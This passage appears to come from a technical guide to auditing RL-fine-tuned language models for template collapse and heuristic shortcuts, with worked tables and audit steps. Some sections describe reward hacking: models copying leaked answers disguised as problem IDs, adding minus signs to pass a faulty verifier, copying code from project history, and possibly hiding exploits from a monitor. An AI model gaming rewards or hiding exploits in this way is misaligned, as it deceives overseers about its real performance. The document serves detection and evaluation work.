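Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, but the developers can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. For each piece of reasoning, they compute the probability the policy assigns to that text after its own prompt and after every other prompt in the batch. The *retrieval accuracy* is the fraction of texts whose own prompt gives the highest probability. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, this accuracy falls to chance, which is 25% with four prompts.

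This invented example has one piece of reasoning for each of four prompts, A to D. The numbers are log-probabilities under the four prompts, in that order, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Reasoning from | Healthy policy | Best match | Collapsed policy | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60, −90, −85, −95 | A | −60.2, −60.0, −60.3, −60.1 | B |
| B | −88, −55, −92, −80 | B | −58.1, −58.3, −58.0, −58.2 | C |
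| C | −91, −84, −62, −89 | C | −61.1, −61.2, −60.9, −61.0 | C |
| D | −86, −90, −83, −58 | D | −59.4, −59.1, −59.2, −59.3 | B |

The healthy policy's retrieval accuracy is 100% and the collapsed policy's is 25%, but four texts are far too few in practice. Even with 64 texts from four prompts, a fully collapsed policy would have an accuracy of about 14% to 36%. Using more prompts helps by lowering chance accuracy, which is about 1.6% with 64 prompts. The method needs no second model, but it must score every text under every prompt.

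The *RAGEN-2* experiments mostly trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles, navigation and math. Mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Checking the output format didn't help, because some runs with low mutual information still followed it almost perfectly.

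A correlation of 0.39 is strong enough to justify a warning, but too weak to conclude that a policy has collapsed. Some of the runs used a training method that raises both mutual information and success, which may account for part of the correlation. The paper also includes a clear exception on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where training on only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

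Retrieval accuracy can also be high when a policy restates the question and then recites a template, because the restated text makes the output easy to match to its prompt. Removing the restated text before scoring would help, as would replacing the question and checking whether the later steps change.

### Why low reward variance may cause it

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to prompts on which all the rollouts earn similar rewards. The task's contribution to the update depends on differences between those rewards, and the paper derives that its size is at most a constant times their standard deviation. When that standard deviation is near zero, almost all of the update comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs. Neither term depends on whether the reasoning suits the prompt.

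To test this, the team sorted the prompts in each Sokoban training step by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of them.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Task success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
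| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success and mutual information were both much lower for the models trained on low-variance prompts. Entropy would have been misleading, since it was nearly as high in the last row as in the first.

This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but it doesn't establish the rest of the explanation. The KL penalty pulls the policy toward what the starting model would write for the same prompt, which normally depends on the prompt. When *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained on 190 problems where every rollout had earned the same reward, the penalty mainly kept the policy near its starting point. In RAGEN-2's own experiments, changing the strength of the KL penalty or the entropy bonus changed entropy much more than mutual information. If those terms were erasing the policy's dependence on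 the input, changing them should have affected mutual information more.

The share of prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward is easy to log, and as it rises, the policy has less to learn from. To counter this, RAGEN-2 trains only on the prompts with the most reward variance at each step. This raised average success for every model and algorithm tested, although it slightly lowered success on some individual tasks.

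### Finding answers that come too early

Mutual information can't detect a policy that copies a leaked answer, because the copied answer depends on the input. TRACE, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues introduced for such cases, measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. A model that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning, while one that exploits a loophole can earn the reward after very little of it.

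TRACE works in four steps:

1. Save the model's full reasoning for one input.
2. Cut it off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75%, and force the model to answer immediately.
3. Average the reward over a few sampled answers at each point. Wang and colleagues used five for math.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that works out the answer might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.33. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of about 0.98. The threshold is the starting model's average area. If that is 0.40, TRACE flags only the second model's output.

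The researchers built two kinds of loophole for each of two tasks:

| | Leaked answer | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The prompt contains the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt contains a solution, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The policies' written reasoning often looked normal. In one case, a model worked through a counting problem, reached the wrong total and then switched to the leaked answer as if correcting itself. With the faulty math verifier, some models reasoned as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE detects both behaviors because it uses the same reward as training, including the loophole. The models that add a minus sign give negative answers no matter where their reasoning stops, and the verifier accepts them all.

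The team compared TRACE with larger language models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged outputs that were real exploits) and recall (the share of exploits that were flagged). For a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached almost 1.0 on math, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model. On code, TRACE scored 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored below 0.1. When only a quarter of the math problems leaked their answers, or half had the faulty verifier, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

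The team also sorted outputs into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the problem IDs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had already mentioned in the prompt that exploits typically involve hints at the start of the question.

TRACE has several limits. It works only if the model writes out its reasoning, and one small coding model that learned to exploit the faulty verifier stopped doing so. It gives high scores on easy problems, where a capable model may know the answer before it starts to write, and on multiple-choice questions that the model can guess. A policy that has learned to keep writing after it has found the answer will score high on everything. If the starting model already exploits the loophole, the threshold is too high to catch much.

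For most of these, it helps to run the policy and its starting model on problems known to have no loophole, because this shows how much the score has risen for reasons other than exploiting one. A high score on a particular problem is still only a reason to look closer. If a leak is suspected, the decisive test is to replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and see whether the policy copies it.

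The researchers expect that a policy trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to hide the exploit until the end of its reasoning, though they haven't tested this. It is safer to use the score only for monitoring.

### Which test to run after a warning

None of these signs proves that a policy has collapsed. When one appears, the developers should save the checkpoint, read about 50 outputs, and run the test that best distinguishes collapse from a harmless cause.

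| Sign | Likely collapse | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward levels off at a heuristic's score | The policy follows that heuristic | Measure output match, then run a perturbation test |
| Outputs become very short and KL jumps | A stock phrase or bare answer that the grader accepts | Score the same phrase on every input |
| Outputs shorten while held-out accuracy rises | Probably none | Check whether more answers now finish within the limit |
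| Entropy nears zero and held-out accuracy is flat or falling | One output for most inputs | Count identical outputs across different inputs |
| Entropy nears zero while held-out accuracy rises | Possibly the starting model's usual answer every time | Compare with the starting model's majority answer |
| Entropy is steady but retrieval accuracy nears chance | Template collapse | Swap the question and see whether the reasoning changes |
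| Training reward rises but a stronger check's score doesn't | The policy exploits the grader | Read the outputs on which the two checks disagree |
| Partial rewards rise but task success doesn't | Activity that earns reward without doing the task | Score a script that performs only the rewarded actions |
| The policy can earn the reward after little of its reasoning | A leaked answer or a faulty verifier | Replace the suspected leak with a wrong answer, or rescore with a corrected verifier |

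## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test for collapse can come out positive for another reason. A policy can score the same as a heuristic because the metric is poor, match its outputs because the heuristic is usually right, or fail on changed inputs because those inputs are confusing. A verdict of collapse needs a set of results that together rule out these explanations.

### The order of the tests

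Tests that reuse saved outputs come first, because they take almost no compute and may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Score a few trivial outputs with the grader and read about 50 of the policy's outputs. If the grader rewards an empty answer, fix it before going on, since every later score depends on it.
2. Compare the policy's score with each heuristic baseline's, using a margin fixed in advance.
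3. Measure output match with each heuristic, for both the policy and the starting model.
4. Remove or change parts of the input. Someone has to write and check the edits, but 300 edited inputs are enough to measure a share to within about 6 points.
5. If the policy still looks suspicious, search for heuristics that nobody listed.
6. Run control trainings last, and only to find out what the reward contributed, since the verdict on the policy's behavior rarely depends on them.

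The third step is still necessary when a policy clearly outscores a heuristic, because the policy may follow the heuristic on many inputs. If the heuristic scores 50, and the policy follows it on half of the inputs and scores 90 on the other half, the policy averages 70.

### A decision table

| Verdict | Output match on ordinary inputs | Inputs on which the heuristic and the task disagree |
|---|---|---|
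| Collapsed | More than half of inputs | The policy usually gives the heuristic's output, and the starting model or a person can still do the task |
| Partly collapsed | A smaller share, or most inputs of one kind | The policy gives the heuristic's output on about that share or kind of input, and does the task on the rest |
| Same score by other means | Any level | The policy does the task about as often as the starting model, or more often |
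| Undecided | Any level | There are too few inputs, most outputs are neither correct nor the heuristic's, or nobody has shown that the changed task is still possible |

In most cases, the verdict depends on the last column, however closely the policy's output matches the heuristic's. If the match is low but the policy fails on the changed inputs, it may be paraphrasing the heuristic's output, so the developers should compare content instead of wording before reaching a verdict.

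The possible verdicts should include "undecided". *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, a psychology study that sorted people by decision strategy, similarly left participants unclassified when two strategies fitted their choices equally well. It treated participants as guessing when even the best-fitting strategy had an estimated error rate of 40% or more.

### Correcting agreement for chance

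Two systems rarely write the same summary by accident, so output match needs little correction for long texts. On multiple-choice questions, accurate systems agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called *error consistency*. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each system was right or wrong on each item:

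kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a policy and a heuristic are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. If they actually agree on 95% of items, kappa is (0.95 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.84.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement. They recommend resampling the items to get a confidence interval. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.89 with 1,000 items, and from roughly 0.7 to almost 1 with 100.

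A kappa of 0.84 still doesn't prove that the policy follows the heuristic. Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.79 between two image-recognition networks with different designs, although neither was copying the other. Models can make errors on the same items because those items are hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of benchmarks, pairs of language models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The policy's kappa with the heuristic therefore needs a reference value, such as the starting model's kappa with the same heuristic. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, even perfect agreement would leave some doubt, because two sorting algorithms can work differently and always return the same list.

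Kappa is also hard to interpret when the systems are very accurate or differ in accuracy. If one system is right on every item, kappa is zero or undefined. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.55, even if the stronger system is right on every item the weaker one gets right. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 items and aiming for accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

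Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each system gave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are always wrong in different ways would count as perfectly consistent. Their measure, CAPA, counts only identical answers as agreement, and can also use the probabilities each model gives to the options. In the example above, both systems are wrong on 17.5% of items. Suppose each item has four options and each system gives one answer. If they choose the same wrong option on all of those items, CAPA is about 0.86. If they do so on only a third of them, as they would on average if each picked a wrong option at random, it is about 0.52.

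The shared wrong answers are the most useful part of this comparison, because a policy that does the task is unlikely to repeat a heuristic's mistakes. But wrong answers aren't evenly spread, since models may favor certain positions or tempting options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the wrong answers among the questions and counts how many still coincide. The test needs many questions that both models got wrong. One pair in that study had only 12, and the result wasn't significant.

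### Two summarizers with the same score

All the data in this example are invented. Two policies, A and B, were fine-tuned from the same model to summarize news. The developers compare each policy with lead-3 on 1,000 articles, then move each article's key fact to the end and repeat the comparison. As a control, they move a minor detail instead.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Starting model | Lead-3 |
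|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against lead-3 | 49% | 49% | 35% | – |
| Output match with lead-3 | 62% | 4% | 3% | 100% |
| Key fact recalled, original article | 86% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Key fact recalled, minor detail moved | 85% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| Key fact recalled, key fact moved to the end | 18% | 70% | 64% | 2% |

The scores don't distinguish the two policies, because both fall within a parity margin of 45% to 55%. Lead-3 would win 50% of comparisons with itself, so it reproduces (50 − 35)/(49 − 35), or 107%, of either policy's gain.

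Output match makes A look much worse, but a good summarizer might also choose the opening sentences on 62% of news articles.

The moved facts decide the matter. Moving the fact costs the starting model 8 points and A 68 points. The edited articles are therefore still possible to summarize, and the control shows that editing alone does little harm. Splitting the articles by whether A originally matched lead-3 shows where the loss occurred:

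| Key fact recalled after the move | Policy A | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 620 articles on which A matched lead-3 | 3% | 65% |
| 380 other articles | 42% | 62% |

A has collapsed into lead-3. On the articles where it matched the heuristic, it almost never finds a fact that has moved. The starting model rarely matched lead-3 and usually found the fact, so the collapse happened during fine-tuning. A also does worse than the starting model on the other 380 articles, perhaps because it paraphrases the opening of some of them.

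B gets the same score without following lead-3. It recalls 70% of the moved facts, 6 points more than the starting model, with a 95% interval of at most about ±4 points. B could still be following another heuristic. The 2019 news summarizer also skipped unsuitable openings, but it copied nearly all of its sentences from elsewhere in the article, so B's copying still needs to be measured.

Different results on the moved facts would have changed the verdict on A. If A had recalled 66% of them, it would have received the same verdict as B despite its 62% match. If the starting model had recalled only 20%, the verdict would have been "undecided", because the edits might have made the task too hard.

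The verdict also depends on how a match is defined. Suppose the 62% counts summaries that share at least 90% of their words with lead-3. Exact copies might make up only 48%, which would change the verdict to "partly collapsed", while a threshold of 80% might give 71%. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), a study of how people reason about their opponents, addresses a similar problem by showing how its classifications change with the amount of error allowed. The developers can do the same by reporting all three figures.

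### Mixtures of heuristics

A policy might copy the opening of some articles, the ending of others and the longest sentence of the rest. No single heuristic would match most of its outputs, so developers need to test several heuristics together.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this for questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They fitted simple regressions to a language model's preference between the two answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, one regression used only the true difference in size, and another used only the crude cues of which number is larger and which unit is larger.

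| Variation in preference explained | All questions | Questions with nearly equal quantities |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in size | 69% | 2% |
| Two crude cues | 82% | 76% |

Across all questions, the true difference predicts the model's answers nearly as well as the cues do, because they usually favor the same answer. The close questions separate the two explanations. The model's answers also changed as predicted more often when the researchers altered the parts of its internal activity that corresponded to the cues than when they altered the parts that corresponded to the full quantities. This was a base model, so fine-tuning didn't cause the result. Fitting the same regressions to a fine-tuned policy and its starting model would show whether fine-tuning had increased the reliance on crude cues.

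Output match can't distinguish two heuristics that give the same output on every test input. Banavar and Bansak (2026) faced this problem in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, where they classified how survey respondents chose between political candidates. A person who considers only the most important attribute makes the same choices as one who considers every attribute but gives that one an overwhelming weight. Banavar and Bansak therefore also used response times as evidence. For a language model, it is usually easier to write inputs on which the two heuristics disagree.

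A policy can also switch between heuristics at random. If it follows a heuristic on 60% of outputs, ten samples per input will show whether it follows the heuristic every time on 60% of inputs or about six times in ten on every input. In the second case, dividing the inputs into groups won't help predict when it follows the heuristic.

### Heuristics used only on hard inputs

A policy may do the task on easy inputs but fall back on a heuristic on hard ones. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether models from spring 2025 could tell if a string of symbols followed a given set of grammar rules. On short strings, GPT-4.1 models often tried to apply the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length. Some of those guesses were right, so accuracy alone understated the change.

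The change was also visible in the length of the models' reasoning. The correct procedure takes more steps on longer strings, but the models' reasoning grew only up to a point and then got shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini showed the same pattern, although their full reasoning was hidden. Reasoning that gets shorter as inputs get harder is therefore a useful warning sign when developers can see only token counts.

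*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used some on harder versions of the same tasks. The developers should therefore reach a separate verdict for each level of difficulty and test enough inputs at each level. Even if the heuristic never appears in 100 hard inputs, the policy could still be using it on up to about 3% of all hard inputs.

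### Heuristics that nobody listed

To find a heuristic they haven't listed, developers can group similar outputs and look for groups much more common in the policy than in the starting model. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces a tool that does this for agents' actions. The tool summarizes each action without its task-specific details, places similar summaries near each other on a map and highlights areas where one model is overrepresented. On one coding benchmark, it highlighted a cluster of actions in which a model searched a project's history and copied the original code. When the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

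A person still has to decide what a cluster means, because many unusual behaviors are harmless. Reading a small sample is often enough. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) had a strong language model label each cluster from 16 representative examples.

Another method is to fit a small decision tree to predict the policy's outputs. For a multiple-choice policy, the tree could use each option's position, length and word overlap with the question. The correct answer must not be among its inputs, or the tree will predict any accurate policy well. The developers fit the tree on half of the policy's outputs and measure its *fidelity*, the share of the other half that it predicts correctly. Suppose a three-level tree predicts 88% of the policy's choices, and a tree fitted to the starting model in the same way predicts 41%. The policy has then probably picked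 up a simple rule, and the tree shows roughly what it is.

The tree has to be small to count as a simple heuristic. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used trees with about 1,800 decision points to imitate policies that control groups of agents. Trees that large may be accurate, but they are too complex to count.

Any rule found this way is only a candidate, and it needs a perturbation test on new inputs. For example, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent trained to play the video game Pong that easily beat its opponent. Maps of what influenced its decisions highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. It had apparently relied on the opponent's paddle, which tends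 to follow the ball.

### When the heuristic is the best available answer

Sometimes a simple rule is the best response to the information available. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) trained a model on different kinds of decision problem. The model learned to rely mainly on one attribute when it was given the attributes' ranking by importance but not whether higher values of each were better or worse. When it was given those directions instead of the ranking, it learned to weight the attributes about equally.

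Developers can check whether the heuristic is good enough by testing whether a strong model or a careful person, given the same input, beats it on what the developers actually want. If neither does, a policy that follows the heuristic may be good enough for inputs like those in the test. The verdict can still be "collapsed", because it describes the policy's behavior, not its quality. That verdict is still useful because the policy may keep following the rule after the inputs change and the rule stops working.

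### Errors in both directions

An audit can report a collapse that didn't happen. The usual causes are unnatural edits, a heuristic that is right on nearly every test input, and testing too many heuristics. If developers test ten unrelated heuristics and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Retesting any apparent match on new inputs removes most of these false alarms.

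An audit can also miss a collapse because nobody listed the heuristic, the policy paraphrases its output, or the test contains only easy inputs. Before deployment, a miss is usually more serious than a false alarm, which mainly leads to more testing.

Developers can estimate both error rates by auditing systems whose behavior they already know. When Banavar and Bansak tested their method on simulated respondents, it classified most of those who chose by coin flip as counting attributes. An audit of a language model should label a copy fine-tuned on the heuristic's outputs "collapsed". It should label the starting model "partly collapsed" when the heuristic's outputs replace the model's on both the original and edited versions of a random 30% of inputs. If the audit gets these wrong, developers need to change its thresholds before applying it to the policy.

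### What to report

A report on a suspected collapse should state:

- the starting model, the fine-tuning data and reward, and the number of training runs
- every heuristic tested, as code that others can run, and which ones the developers thought of only after reading the outputs
- the parity margin and the threshold for a match, and whether the developers fixed them in advance
- the scores of the policy, the heuristic and the starting model on the same inputs, with intervals
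- output match at several thresholds, or chance-corrected agreement with a reference value
- how often the policy and the starting model gave the correct output, the heuristic's output or neither on changed inputs, at each level of difficulty
- the result for each input, which Goel and colleagues recommend releasing so that others can measure similarity themselves
- a verdict that names the heuristic and the inputs it covers, such as "Policy A copies the first three sentences of about 62% of news articles and misses key facts placed later in them"
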